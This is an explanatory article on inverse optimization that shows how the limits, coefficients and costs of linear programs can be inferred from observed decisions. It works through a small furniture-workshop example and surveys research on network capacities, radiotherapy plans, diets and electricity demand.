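# Learning constraints and feasible regions from observed decisions

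## What an observed decision says about hidden limits

Inverse optimization, a branch of operations research, starts with a decision, assumes that whoever made it chose well, and looks for goals or limits under which it would have been the best choice. Ordinary optimization works in the other direction, computing the best decision from a given goal and limits. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) surveys the field and describes uses in transport, healthcare and power systems, such as estimating what drivers care about from the routes they take.

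Most of that work looks for the decision-maker's goals, but the subject here is the limits on their choices. A hospital, a grid operator or a person planning dinner picks the best option available, and an outsider who sees the choice wants to work out which options were available. This is difficult because people leave most options unchosen, and an unchosen option may have been impossible or just worse.

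### A workshop with three limits

The *forward problem* is the optimization problem that the observer assumes the decision maker solves. Take a small workshop that makes x₁ tables and x₂ chairs a day. It has tops for three tables, seats for three chairs, and labour for four pieces of furniture in total:

x₁ ≤ 3, x₂ ≤ 3, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0.

Fractions are allowed, since a half-finished table can be completed the next day. The *feasible region* is the set of all decisions that satisfy every constraint. Here it is a pentagon with corners at (0,0), (3,0), (3,1), (1,3) and (0,3). Each constraint has the form a·x ≤ b, where the number b is the *limit* and the vector a holds the *coefficients*. For labour, a = (1,1) and b = 4. A constraint is *active* at a decision x if a·x = b, and *slack* if a·x < b.

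Now suppose a table earns 3 and a chair earns 2. By convention the decision maker minimizes c·x, where c is the *cost vector*, and profits are negative costs, so c = (−3,−2). A forward problem with a linear objective and linear constraints is a *linear program*:

minimize c·x subject to aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m.

Because the feasible region is bounded, at least one of its corners is a best solution, so checking the five corners is enough. In the order above, their profits are 0, 9, 11, 9 and 6, so the workshop makes three tables and one chair. If the profits change to 2 per table and 3 per chair, the totals become 0, 6, 9, 11 and 9, and the workshop switches to one table and three chairs.

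The *shadow price* of a constraint is how much the best objective value would improve if its limit went up by one unit. At profits (3,2), a fourth table top lets the workshop make (4,0) and earn 12 instead of 11, so the table limit has a shadow price of 1. A fifth unit of labour lets it make (3,2) and earn 13, so labour has a shadow price of 2. A fourth chair seat would add no profit, because two seats are already unused. These rates apply to small changes. A fifth table top would add no more profit than the fourth, because labour runs out first. The textbook chapter *Sensitivity Analysis and Duality* (Vella, 2021) computes the "stable ranges" within which features of a solution stay the same.

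Shadow prices also give a quick proof that a decision is optimal. Linear programs come in pairs, as the lecture notes *Linear Programming Notes VI* put it, and the second program of the pair, the *dual*, uses the same numbers as the first. Its unknowns are prices yᵢ ≥ 0, one for each constraint. The prices have to account for the profit on every product, which in symbols is c + y₁a₁ + … + yₘaₘ = 0, and the dual problem is to find prices that do so with the smallest total y·b. (The two conditions x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 are constraints as well. Both are slack at the two decisions above, so their prices are zero and they drop out.) With prices 1, 0 and 2, every feasible plan satisfies

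3x₁ + 2x₂ = 1·x₁ + 0·x₂ + 2·(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1·3 + 0·3 + 2·4 = 11.

No plan can earn more than 11, and (3,1) earns exactly that. At profits (2,3), the prices 0, 1 and 2 also give an upper bound of 11, because 2x₁ + 3x₂ = x₂ + 2(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 3 + 8 = 11. The plan (1,3) earns exactly this amount. *Strong duality* is the theorem that every linear program with an optimal solution has prices whose bound equals the optimal value.

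The cap equals the profit only when every constraint with a positive price is active. This condition is called *complementary slackness*, or yᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ·x) = 0 for every i. Complementary slackness, feasibility, nonnegative prices and the equation that accounts for the profits together form the *optimality conditions*. A decision x is optimal exactly when there is some y that satisfies these conditions with it. Nonlinear convex problems have similar conditions, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which use gradients in place of the linear program's coefficients.

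The *inverse problem* uses the same conditions but swaps what is given and what is unknown. Chan and colleagues use the name *inverse-feasible set* for all the parameter values under which an observed decision is optimal:

Θ(x̂) = {θ : x̂ is optimal in the forward problem with parameters θ}.

Suppose an observer knows the workshop's three constraints and sees the decision (3,1), but does not know the profits p₁ and p₂. The chair limit is slack, so its price is zero, and the profits must equal y₁(1,0) + y₃(1,1). Any profits with p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ 0 fit, so the observer learns that a table earns at least as much as a chair and that a chair doesn't lose money. Profits of (5,1) would have led to the same choice as profits of (3,2).

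### Four kinds of data

If an observer knows the objective, an optimal decision shows that the decision was possible and that every better one was not. When the workshop earns 3 per table and 2 per chair and chooses three tables and one chair, (3,1), it earns 11. The observer can then rule out (4,0) and (3,2), which would have earned 12 and 13. But the observer can't tell that (0,4) breaks the chair limit and (0,3) doesn't, because they would have earned only 8 and 6, and the workshop would have chosen neither even if both were possible.

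Sometimes the observer has only feasible decisions, with no reason to think they were the best available, as in a log of ordinary production days. Each day is a point in the feasible region, and if the region is convex, every average of those points is in it too. But the log can't show that any decision is infeasible, because a workshop with no limits could have produced the same log. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2020), in *Inferring Linear Feasible Regions using Inverse Optimization*, combine data on feasible and optimal decisions. They take many feasible observations and a known cost vector, and assume that only the observation with the best objective value was optimal.

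Prices are a different kind of evidence, because in some markets they come from shadow prices. *Inverse Optimization for the Recovery of Market Structure from Market Outcomes* (Birge, Hortacsu and Pavlin, 2017) studies electricity markets, where the optimization that clears the market also sets the price at each location. A positive shadow price means that a constraint is active. If somebody published the workshop's labour price of 2, a rival would know that the workshop had used all its labour, without seeing what it had made. A price of zero is much weaker evidence, since the constraint could have a lot of slack or none.

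Finally, someone may say whether an option is feasible. This is the only one of the four that can establish that (0,4) is impossible at profits (3,2), because people can label an option without wanting it. The answers can come from records or from questions put to a user. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi (2022), in *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions*, use radiotherapy plans that oncologists had accepted or rejected. But a "no" may not mean that the option is infeasible. In their earlier paper, Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh mention that an oncologist may reject a plan that meets every guideline because they believe a better one is achievable. An observer who treats that plan as infeasible would infer a limit that doesn't exist.

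### Why most studies held the constraints fixed

One reason is that costs are easy to learn. Chan and colleagues trace this to a 2001 paper by Ravindra Ahuja and James Orlin, who showed that the inverse of a linear program can itself be a linear program. This is because the optimality conditions are linear in the unknowns c and y when the observer knows every aᵢ and bᵢ and has seen x̂. The condition c + y₁a₁ + … + yₘaₘ = 0 is already linear, and complementary slackness, yᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ·x̂) = 0, is linear because the bracket is a known number. The observer then chooses one of the many cost vectors that fit, usually the one closest to a prior guess.

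Another reason, arguably a better one, is that an observer who may invent constraints can make any decision optimal, as Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi point out. Had the workshop chosen (2,2) at profits (3,2), the invented constraint 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 10 would have made that choice optimal. The usual measure of fit for a cost vector, how far the observed decision falls short of the optimum, would then be zero whatever the workshop did.

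Researchers also still argue from physics for taking constraints as given. *Hierarchical Decision Making with Structured Policies* (Wang, Zhou and Yang, 2026) builds controllers for vehicle fleets, inventories and mobile robots, in which a policy trained by reinforcement learning sets subgoals and a small optimization problem picks each action. It learns the objective of that problem from expert demonstrations but not the constraints, because constraints are "typically dictated by physical requirements". That seems reasonable for a robot whose equations of motion the engineers wrote themselves. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (October 2026) also takes the feasible region as given in every state and learns only the weights of the objective.

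But a physical constraint can still be hidden from the person trying to infer it. How much power a transmission line can carry depends heavily on physics, yet Birge and colleagues had to infer transmission constraints from prices because the Midcontinent ISO, a grid operator in the central United States, did not reveal them to market participants.

Other limits have little to do with physics. Radiotherapy has written guidelines, with dose limits for the tumour and the organs around it, but an oncologist decides whether to accept a plan. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi checked breast-cancer plans against eight such limits. Every accepted plan met the two limits for the heart, but each of the other six limits held in only 30% to 57% of the accepted plans, and no accepted plan met all eight. These percentages don't reflect 105 separate clinical judgments, because only five of the 105 plans were real.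 The researchers made the rest by randomly perturbing the doses in those five by 20%, and labelled each copy as accepted or rejected to match its original. Still, an observer who took the written limits as the constraints would have declared every accepted plan infeasible.

Diet records can also reveal hidden limits. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh took 100 daily records of what people ate, covering 26 foods, and looked for the diet with the most protein under eight known limits on nutrients and servings. The result included more than nine servings of juice and six of sausage, which breaks a rule that nobody had written down. When they inferred 30 extra constraints from the records, the recommended amounts became moderate, and the differences in servings between the diet and a recorded day, added up across foods, fell from an average of 30.5 to 15.2. Closeness to past meals is only a proxy for whether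 anyone would eat the diet. It is also debatable whether a dislike of a seventh sausage is a limit or a preference that can be traded off against other goals, and observed meals may be unable to settle this.

Fixing the wrong constraints can also mislead an observer who then fits the costs. Suppose the workshop makes (2,1). Every constraint is slack there, so no nonzero profits make it optimal, and an observer who trusts the three limits has to treat it as an error. But the workshop may be keeping one table top and one unit of labour in reserve. With limits of 2 tables and 3 pieces in total, (2,1) is the best plan at profits (3,2). *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters* (Chan and Kaw, 2018) makes this point about planners who guard against uncertainty. A radiotherapy plan that allows for the patient's breathing can look needlessly poor to someone who leaves the safety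 margin out of the model.

Some behaviour is hard to reproduce by learning costs alone. *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou, 2025) gives an example with two generators that must together meet one unit of demand. The first costs s per unit and the second costs 1 − s. As s passes one half, the cheapest plan jumps from running only the first to running only the second. A model that learns a quadratic cost without the demand constraint predicts output that changes linearly with s, while one that learns the constraint reproduces the jump.

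### Where the nonconvexity comes from

Ren and colleagues say that most of the literature learned only objectives because learning constraints leads to nonconvex problems. The nonconvexity comes from one of the optimality conditions above, c + y₁a₁ + … + yₘaₘ = 0. The observer doesn't know the multipliers yᵢ, so if the coefficients aᵢ are unknown too, each term is a product of two unknowns instead of an unknown times a known vector. Chan and Kaw also attribute the difficulty to this equation.

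Suppose the observer of the workshop doesn't know how much labour a chair takes, and calls the amount α. The chair limit is slack at (3,1), so the equation for chairs becomes αy₃ = 2. Both α = 1 with y₃ = 2 and α = 2 with y₃ = 1 solve it, but their average, 1.5 and 1.5, gives 2.25. The average of two solutions to a convex problem is always a solution, so this problem is not convex, and a search that keeps improving can get stuck short of the best answer, which can't happen in a convex problem. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh gave a general-purpose nonlinear solver a small problem with 19 points in the plane and six unknown constraints, and in most versions it failed to find the best answer. They then found a reformulation that avoids the products of unknowns. Published prices also help, because a known price turns a product of two unknowns into a linear term. Chan and Kaw note that Birge and his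 coauthors assumed partial access to the shadow prices.

If the limits are unknown, the problem remains even when the coefficients are known, because complementary slackness, yᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ·x̂) = 0, contains the product of the unknown price yᵢ and the unknown limit bᵢ. The decision (3,1) at profits (3,2) is again an example, now with known coefficients and all three limits unknown. The profit equations force the table limit to have a price of at least 1, so that limit must be 3. Either the labour limit is 4 and the chair limit is at least 1, or the chair limit is 1 and the labour limit is at least 4. A chair limit of 3 with a labour limit of 4 therefore explains the decision, and so does a chair limit of 1 with a labour limit of 6. Their average, a chair limit of 2 with a labour limit of 5, does not, because the workshop would have made a second chair. Chan and colleagues describe the standard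 way to handle such alternatives, which is to give each constraint a variable that can only be 0 or 1, for "active" or "price zero". This removes the products and leaves a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

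## Recovering the limits of known constraints

An observer may know which resources limit a workshop without knowing how much of each is available. A rival furniture maker would know that a table needs one top and that every piece takes one unit of labour, and could look up the profits, but might not know how many tops arrive each morning. In symbols, the rival knows the coefficients aᵢ and the cost vector c, but not the limits bᵢ. Budgets and the capacities of warehouses and power lines can also be limits of this kind.

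### What a shadow price says about a limit

An observed decision x̂ is feasible, so each limit bᵢ is at least the observed use, aᵢ·x̂. By complementary slackness, the limit equals aᵢ·x̂ if its shadow price is positive, and can be any value at or above aᵢ·x̂ if the shadow price is zero.

The observer usually can't see the shadow prices either, but can sometimes work out that at least one of them must be positive. The decision (3,1) at profits (3,2) again shows that the table limit is 3, but not why the workshop made only one chair. The shadow prices of seats and labour must satisfy y₂ + y₃ = 2, so at least one of them is positive. This means that the seat limit is 1, the labour limit is 4, or both, and the observer can't tell which.

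Watching for longer doesn't help if a table always earns more than a chair, because the workshop keeps making (3,1). But suppose the profits change to (2,3) and the workshop makes (1,3). Now

y₁ + y₃ = 2 and y₂ + y₃ = 3,

so y₃ is at most 2, y₂ is at least 1 and the chair limit is 3. That also settles the first day. Two seats were unused then, so y₂ was zero, y₃ was 2, and the labour limit is 4. Two days have fixed all three limits.

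Even a suboptimal decision could have determined the labour limit. If the workshop had once made two chairs, the chair limit would have to be at least 2, so labour must have run out at (3,1). The observer would still not know the exact chair limit.

With clean data, it is easy to find limits that fit by setting each one to the highest recorded use. If any fixed limits make every observed decision optimal, these will too. The true limits can't be below the highest recorded use, and any constraint that ever had a positive shadow price was fully used that day, so its highest recorded use is its true limit. The other constraints never affected a decision, so lowering their limits to the highest recorded use keeps every decision optimal. This gives limits of 3, 1 and 4 after the first day and 3, 3 and 4 after the second. But these are the smallest limits that fit, and the true limit of a constraint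 that never affected a decision could be far higher.

### Why the search needs yes-or-no variables

Suppose the observer has a prior guess of the limits and wants the closest limits that fit the data. A guess of 2 chairs and 5 units of labour doesn't fit the first day's data, but lowering either limit by one unit would make it fit, so the observer has to try both.

This is where the 0-or-1 variables mentioned earlier come in, one zᵢ for each constraint. Chan and colleagues write out the conditions for the harder case in which the costs are unknown too. In the notation used here, they are

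bᵢ − aᵢ·x̂ ≤ M·zᵢ and yᵢ ≤ M·(1 − zᵢ),

where M is a number large enough not to exclude any plausible limit or price. If zᵢ = 0, the limit has to equal the observed use and the price is free. If zᵢ = 1, the price has to be zero and the limit can be higher. On the workshop's first day there are eight settings of the three variables, and three of them work. The table constraint must have zᵢ = 0, and the other two can't both have zᵢ = 1.

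If the limits stay the same every day and the data are clean, one such variable per constraint is enough for any number of days, since each limit is either at its record or above it. If the limits change from hour to hour, each hour needs its own variables, and the problem grows quickly.

### How hard it is to find the closest limits

We may not be able to tell from observed decisions which constraint is limiting them. Suppose a firm ships ten loads a day. Six take a route made up of two roads, each costing 1 per load, and four take a direct road that costs 5. Moving a load from the direct road to the cheaper route would save 3, so one of the two roads on that route must be limited to six loads, but the shipments alone don't determine which. If the observer had guessed capacities of 8 for the first road and 11 for the second, the explanation closest to that guess is that the first road's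 capacity is 6.

In *Capacity Inverse Minimum Cost Flow Problem*, Güler and Hamacher (2007) studied this problem for networks of any size. The observer knows the costs, sees a flow and has a guess at each capacity. The goal is to find the smallest change to the guesses that makes the observed flow the cheapest possible. They used the fact that a flow is cheapest exactly when no rerouting would save money. The only way to block a rerouting by changing capacities is to take a link that would gain flow and lower its capacity to the flow it already carries. For some flows, such as one that sends goods round a loop at a positive cost, no change to the capacities works.

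In a large network the reroutings overlap, and one full road may block many of them. Güler and Hamacher proved that minimizing the total change in capacities is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. They showed that a solver for this problem could also solve the feedback arc set problem, which is to find the fewest arrows to remove from a diagram so that no loops remain. They also proved that the problem is hard to approximate to within an arbitrarily small error.

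The problem becomes much easier if the observer minimizes the largest single change instead. A greedy algorithm finds a rerouting that saves money, blocks it by reducing capacity on the road where the smallest reduction is enough, and repeats until no rerouting saves money. Every such rerouting has to be blocked somewhere, so always choosing the smallest reduction can't make the largest one bigger than necessary. For n junctions and m roads, the running time grows at most in proportion to n·m².

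But the greedy algorithm can fill roads unnecessarily. Güler and Hamacher added a second phase that tries to reopen them. With this phase, the number of full roads matched the smallest possible number on 7 of 21 grid-shaped test networks and was never more than 20% above it. On 12 transportation networks it never matched the minimum, and in the worst case the algorithm filled 26 roads when 19 would have been enough. Anyone who treated the full roads as a list of bottlenecks would be wrong about some of them. Even an exact answer is only the explanation closest to the guess, and which explanation is closest depends on how the observer measures the change.

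Dempe and Lohse (2006), in *Inverse Linear Programming*, let both the limits and the costs vary, subject to known linear equations. They dropped the assumption that some allowed values make the observed decision optimal, and instead looked for the decision closest to it that is optimal under some allowed values. This is a *bilevel* problem, with one optimization inside another. The outer problem optimizes over the limits and costs, and the inner one is the forward problem. They had to exclude costs that make every feasible decision equally good, because any feasible decision would count as optimal under those costs.

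Dempe and Lohse's main result is a test of whether a proposed answer is locally best. Complementary slackness splits the problem near that answer into convex problems, which differ in the variables they hold at zero. The answer is locally best if it is best in every one of them. There can be a great many of these problems, but they showed that the test takes polynomial time under mild conditions. It can't rule out a better answer further away.

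Černý and Hladík (2016), in *Inverse optimization*, considered an observer who sees only the optimal value, not the decision. The task is to find limits, within given intervals, that produce that value. For example, a rival might know only that the workshop earned 11 at profits of 3 per table and 2 per chair. Limits of 3 tables, 3 chairs and 4 units of labour fit, but so do limits of 1, 4 and 5, under which the workshop would make one table and four chairs.

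They proved that deciding whether any limits in the intervals fit is NP-complete, even if the observer knows the coefficients and costs exactly. The same question takes polynomial time if the feasible region is known and bounded and only the costs come from intervals. In their setup the variables can't be negative, so the lowest costs give the lowest optimal value and the highest costs give the highest, and the observer only has to check whether the reported value lies between them. With unknown limits, even finding the worst possible optimal value is NP-hard.

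If the observer knows which limits give the lowest and highest values, and the value changes continuously in between, the observer can find limits that fit by repeatedly halving the line between them. Many other limits will usually fit too. Černý and Hladík showed that the set of all fitting limits is a union of polytopes (flat-sided shapes). In their example with two unknown limits, the pairs that fit a given value form a chain of line segments.

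### Households that respond to electricity prices

All of this assumes that the decisions are exactly optimal or that the observer has a precise target. Saez-Gallego, Morales and colleagues (2016), in *A Data-Driven Bidding Model for a Cluster of Price-Responsive Consumers of Electricity*, studied real households, for which neither assumption holds. Their data came from an experiment in Washington and Oregon between May 2006 and March 2007, in which 27 households received a new electricity price every fifteen minutes. Controllers and thermostats switched appliances on and off according to the price and the owners' preferences.

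The researchers treated all 27 households as one decision maker that maximizes the benefit of using electricity minus its cost. Its constraints are a minimum and maximum consumption and maximum rates at which consumption can rise or fall from one hour to the next. The researchers knew the form of these constraints but not the limits or the benefits, both of which they let vary with the outdoor temperature and the hour of the day.

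The inverse problem was to make the model's optimal consumption match the measured consumption as closely as possible. Exact methods, including ones with binary variables, couldn't find a good solution in a reasonable time for realistic amounts of data. So the researchers replaced complementary slackness, which requires each constraint's dual variable or slack to be zero, with a penalty. They added the sum of all the dual variables and slacks, multiplied by a weight L, to the forecast error. This gives a linear program, though its solution may violate complementary slackness. They then fixed the estimated limits and refitted the benefits with a second linear program that made the measured consumption as close to optimal as possible.

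They chose L by testing forecasts on past data. Then, at noon each day, they used three months of history to predict the next day's hourly consumption, taking the actual prices and weather as known. They compared the results with two other models. One was an autoregression, which predicts consumption from its own past values and from other variables such as weather. The other was a simpler inverse model that took its limits from the previous week's data, including the fastest rises and falls, and kept them constant through the day. The average percentage errors were:

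| Month | Autoregression | Limits from the past week | Estimated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | 23.5% | 49.5% | 14.6% |
| December 2006 | 27.5% | 58.6% | 19.0% |
| March 2007 | 25.1% | 83.7% | 19.5% |

The simpler model, which is close to the highest-use rule that works for clean data, did badly here. Its limits didn't change with the hour or the weather, so only the benefits could account for the daily pattern. Saez-Gallego and colleagues concluded that price was not the main driver of consumption.

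It is less clear whether the better model found real limits. Its "maximum consumption" at three in the morning may mostly reflect that people are asleep, and is probably less than the 27 houses could draw. A large L also pushes the minimum and maximum together, until the model becomes a regression on temperature and time and the price has no effect. The best L was lower in December than in the other two months, which the researchers took as a sign of more flexibility in the cold, when electric water heaters run most.

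A simulation is a better check on that interpretation because its designers know how much flexibility there is. *Short-term Forecasting of Price-responsive Loads Using Inverse Optimization* (Saez-Gallego and Morales, 2016) simulated 100 buildings with heat pumps. The buildings had to stay at a set temperature in one version and had a comfort range of 2 °C in the other. The method used one linear program to fit a minimum and maximum for total consumption, then another to fit the benefits.

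Without a comfort range, forecasts were best when the minimum and maximum were the same, leaving no room for a response to price. With a comfort range, the best interval was wide, and forecasts one hour ahead had 32% less error than those of a time-series model. The width of the interval therefore reflected real flexibility. But the researchers wanted limits that forecast well, even if some observed consumption fell outside them, and they didn't claim to have recovered any building's true constraints.

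*Estimating the Unobservable Components of Electricity Demand Response* (2024) goes further and infers activity behind the meter from a customer's net demand at the grid connection. Its forecasts are more accurate than those of time-series and machine-learning methods on real data. This accuracy is useful to a grid operator, but it is only indirect evidence about the hidden components, since different combinations of them can produce the same net demand.

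### A known shape of unknown size

A pool of buildings has limits in every hour, and heating now reduces the need for heating later. Estimating a separate minimum and maximum for each hour loses that connection. An alternative is to start with the feasible region of one prototype building and assume that the pool's region has the same shape, with an unknown scale and position. If the prototype has limits hᵢ, a copy scaled by s and shifted by t has limits

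bᵢ = s·hᵢ + aᵢ·t.

The observer then estimates s and t instead of estimating every limit separately. Forecasters have done this for pools of buildings by minimizing the average forecast error. They used two linear programs to find a starting point for a nonlinear solver.

The assumption can replace a lot of data. Suppose the rival assumes that the workshop's region is a scaled copy of the original pentagon, with no shift, so its limits are 3s, 3s and 4s. If the workshop makes (3,1) at profits (3,2), the rival can infer from that one day that the table limit is 3, so s = 1, the chair limit is 3 and the labour limit is 4. But if the shape is wrong, and the workshop really has one chair seat and six units of labour, it will still make (3,1) that day, and the rival will wrongly infer the same limits.

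## Recovering the coefficients of a linear program

If the observer knows the limits but not the coefficients, the faces of the feasible region can tilt. Suppose the rival furniture maker knows that the workshop has four units of labour a day, but not how much labour a table takes (α₁) or a chair takes (α₂). The rival knows the other two limits and the profits of 3 and 2, and sees the workshop make (3,1). A second chair would have earned another 2, and there was a seat for it, so labour must have run out:

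3α₁ + α₂ = 4.

This reasoning determined the labour limit when it was the only unknown, but here there is one equation for two unknowns. A chair could take one unit of labour, or two units if a table takes two-thirds of a unit. Any α₂ from 8/11 to 4 is consistent with the decision. Below 8/11, chairs would earn more per unit of labour than tables, and the workshop would have made more chairs.

A second decision can determine both coefficients. If the profits change to (2,3) and the workshop makes (1,3), labour must have run out again, so α₁ + 3α₂ = 4. Together with the equation from the first decision, this gives α₁ = α₂ = 1. With n products, the rival would need n decisions at which labour ran out, and the mix of products would have to vary enough for the equations to have only one solution.

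### One decision and unknown costs

Chan and Kaw give the observer even less to work with. Their observer knows every limit bᵢ but sees only one decision, x̂, and doesn't know the costs. (Chan and colleagues present the problem in their survey with known costs. In the original paper the costs are free, and the solution depends on this.)

Their first model minimizes the *duality gap*, which is the distance between what the observed decision achieved and the bound that the shadow prices give. If the gap is zero, the decision was optimal. In the notation used here, the model chooses coefficients aᵢ, costs c and prices yᵢ to

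minimize c·x̂ + y₁b₁ + … + yₘbₘ

subject to aᵢ·x̂ ≤ bᵢ and yᵢ ≥ 0 for every i,

c + y₁a₁ + … + yₘaₘ = 0,

y₁ + … + yₘ = 1.

The observer can add convex restrictions on the coefficients, such as a plausible range for the labour in a chair.

The last line is a normalization. Without it, the observer could set every price and cost to zero, and the gap would be zero whatever the workshop did. All-zero coefficients could cause a similar problem, because the constraint would reduce to 0 ≤ bᵢ and restrict nothing. Chan and Kaw therefore assume that, for each constraint, either the limit is negative, which makes 0 ≤ bᵢ false, or the observer's restrictions exclude all-zero coefficients. The workshop's limits are positive, so its observer would need a restriction, such as a minimum amount of labour per chair.

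The model looks hard because it multiplies unknown prices by unknown coefficients. But the third line gives c in terms of the other unknowns, and substituting it into the objective gives

y₁(b₁ − a₁·x̂) + … + yₘ(bₘ − aₘ·x̂).

Each bracket is the slack of one constraint. Since the dual variables are nonnegative and add up to 1, the duality gap is a weighted average of the slacks. An average can't be lower than its smallest term, so the gap is smallest when all the weight is on the constraint with the least slack.

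The observer can therefore take each constraint in turn and find the allowed coefficients that make its slack as small as possible while keeping x̂ feasible. The constraint with the smallest minimum slack gets a dual variable of 1, and the others get 0. With m constraints, the observer solves m convex problems, which are linear programs if the restrictions on the coefficients are linear. In one of Chan and Kaw's examples, the smallest possible slacks are 3, 18 and 2, so the smallest possible gap is 2. Since none of these slacks is zero, the restrictions don't allow any region with x̂ on its boundary.

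However, comparisons between slacks depend on the units. Measuring labour in minutes instead of hours multiplies its slack by 60, which can change which constraint the method picks.

### Moving the nearest face

If the coefficients are unrestricted, the observer can choose them to make any nonzero decision x̂ exactly optimal. (At x̂ = 0, changing a coefficient has no effect.) Chan and Kaw's second model therefore starts from a prior guess âᵢ for each coefficient vector and minimizes the total change needed to make x̂ optimal for some nonzero costs.

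They prove that this is possible exactly when x̂ satisfies every constraint and at least one is active. If every slack is positive, their weighted average is too, so the gap can't be zero. If a constraint is active, costs perpendicular to its face make x̂ optimal.

So the observer has to make one constraint active. For a given constraint, the coefficient vectors with a·x̂ = b form a line in two dimensions, or a hyperplane in more, and x̂ is perpendicular to it. Measured by ordinary distance, the closest vector to the guess is its projection onto that line:

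a = â − [(â·x̂ − b) / ‖x̂‖²] x̂,

which is a distance |â·x̂ − b| / ‖x̂‖ from the guess. The observer computes this distance for each constraint and moves the one with the smallest. If x̂ breaks some of the guessed constraints, those have to move anyway, and moving each one just far enough also makes it active. The full result covers other ways of measuring distance and lets the user weight the constraints, which can correct for a bad choice of units.

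Chan and Kaw's worked example uses constraints of the form a·x ≥ b, so the slack is a·x̂ − b. The observed decision is (−2,6), and the guessed constraints are

x₁ ≥ −6, x₂ ≥ −6, −2x₁ − x₂ ≥ −10.

Their slacks are 4, 12 and 8. Dividing by the length of x̂, which is √40 or about 6.32, gives distances of 0.63, 1.90 and 1.26. The first constraint is the closest, so its coefficients change from (1,0) to

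(1,0) − (4/40)·(−2,6) = (1.2, −0.6).

The constraint is now active, because 1.2·(−2) − 0.6·6 = −6. The other two constraints are unchanged, and the inferred cost vector is also (1.2, −0.6).

The new face is no longer vertical. It crosses the old one at (−6,−2), so the feasible region loses some decisions above that point and gains some below it. For instance, (−5,5) was feasible under the guess and now isn't, while (−7,−5) has become feasible. Changing a limit can't both remove and add decisions, since it only moves the face in or out.

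The projection can also produce a constraint with all-zero coefficients. Chan and Kaw exclude this by assuming that no limit is zero and no guess is all zeros. In their example without this assumption, the observed decision is (2,2) and the guessed constraint is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The nearest coefficients that make the constraint active are (0,0), so the constraint no longer restricts the decision, and the inferred costs are also zero.

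They suggest three ways around this, but these give very different costs for the same observed decision. Raising the limit from 0 to 0.1 gives costs of (0.025, 0.025), so both variables are costly. Putting a higher weight on this constraint makes a different constraint move instead, and the costs become (−0.25, −1.25), so both variables are beneficial. Changing the first guessed coefficient from 1 to 1.1 makes one variable costly and the other beneficial.

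### The costs may be unreasonable

Both models set the cost vector perpendicular to the constraint they pick. Chan and Kaw acknowledge that the resulting costs may be unreasonable in the application.

Suppose the workshop makes 2.5 tables and half a chair a day, and the observer guesses the coefficients correctly. Making the table, chair and labour constraints active would take changes of 0.20, 0.98 and 0.39 respectively. The table constraint needs the smallest change, so its coefficients move from (1, 0) to about (1.19, 0.04). The inferred profits are in the same proportion, so a table earns 31 times as much as a chair. The new coefficients also imply that a chair uses 4% of a table top. The observer could rule that out by fixing the chair coefficient at zero, but then the coefficients become (1.2, 0) and a chair earns nothing.

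If the real profits are 3 and 2, neither answer explains what the workshop did. With a unit of labour and plenty of seats to spare, it would have made more chairs. The table constraint is the only active one after it has moved, and no other ratio of profits would make the decision optimal.

The obvious remedy is to restrict the costs too, but the method works because it can put all the weight on one constraint and use whatever costs result. Chan and Kaw leave this to future work and say it is unknown whether the problem would still be tractable.

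A second remedy uses known costs. If x̂ is optimal, every feasible decision must satisfy c·x ≥ c·x̂. Chan and colleagues explain how Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh add this inequality as a face of the region, so that the remaining constraints only have to keep x̂ feasible. But the new face comes from the costs and may not match any real resource. In the workshop, the decision (3,1) at profits (3,2) gives the face 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 11. If the observer uses it in place of the labour constraint and the profits change to (2,3), the predicted plan is three chairs and 1⅔ tables, which would take 4⅔ units of labour when the workshop has only four.

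The observer could also collect more decisions, because a single decision doesn't determine the slope of a face. But several noisy decisions may not all fit inside one plausible region, so the model would have to allow some to be infeasible. Chan and Kaw didn't know whether that version would be tractable either. *Efficient Learning of Decision-Making Models* (2022) fits models to many noisy decisions by updating one block of unknowns at a time. The method is only guaranteed to reach a point that satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which may not be the best solution, so the starting guess matters.

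### Learning from decisions under changing conditions

Tan, Terekhov and Delong (2020), in *Learning Linear Programs from Optimal Decisions*, learned the costs, coefficients and limits together from many decisions. All three can depend on observed conditions u, such as the time, prices or weather, and on unknown weights w that are the same for every decision. In the workshop, u could be the day's market prices, and one of the weights could be the labour needed to make a chair.

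Their problem is bilevel, like Dempe and Lohse's. For each observation k, the inner problem solves the linear program under the conditions uₖ and predicts a decision xₖ*. The outer problem looks for the weights that

minimize the average loss between xₖ* and the observed x̂ₖ

subject to A(uₖ,w)x̂ₖ ≤ b(uₖ,w) for every k,

where the rows of A are the coefficient vectors and b lists the limits.

One possible loss is the squared distance between the two decisions, but if several decisions are equally good, this distance depends on which one the solver returns. The alternative is the difference in their costs, |c·(x̂ − x*)|, which avoids that problem but can be zero even when the observed decision is infeasible. For example, if tables and chairs earn 1 each, four chairs earn as much as one table and three chairs, even though the workshop has only three seats. The outer problem therefore requires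 every observed decision to be feasible. The observer must also rule out zero costs, as in Chan and Kaw's first model.

To improve the weights, the outer problem needs to know how the loss responds to each coefficient. Tan and colleagues prove a formula for this. If z = c·(x̂ − x*), then, with the sign convention used here,

∂z/∂bᵢ = yᵢ and ∂z/∂aᵢⱼ = −yᵢxⱼ*.

The first is the shadow price, and the second is that price times the amount of product j in the predicted plan. At profits (3,2), labour in the workshop has a shadow price of 2 and the best plan includes three tables. If each table took 0.1 more units of labour, the best profit would fall by 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, from 11 to 10.4.

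The formula also shows where the data are uninformative. A slack constraint has a shadow price of zero, so small changes to its limit or coefficients don't affect the loss, which leaves the search no basis for adjusting them. The formula can break down when more constraints meet at the predicted decision than are needed to determine it, because a limit may then have one shadow price for an increase and another for a decrease.

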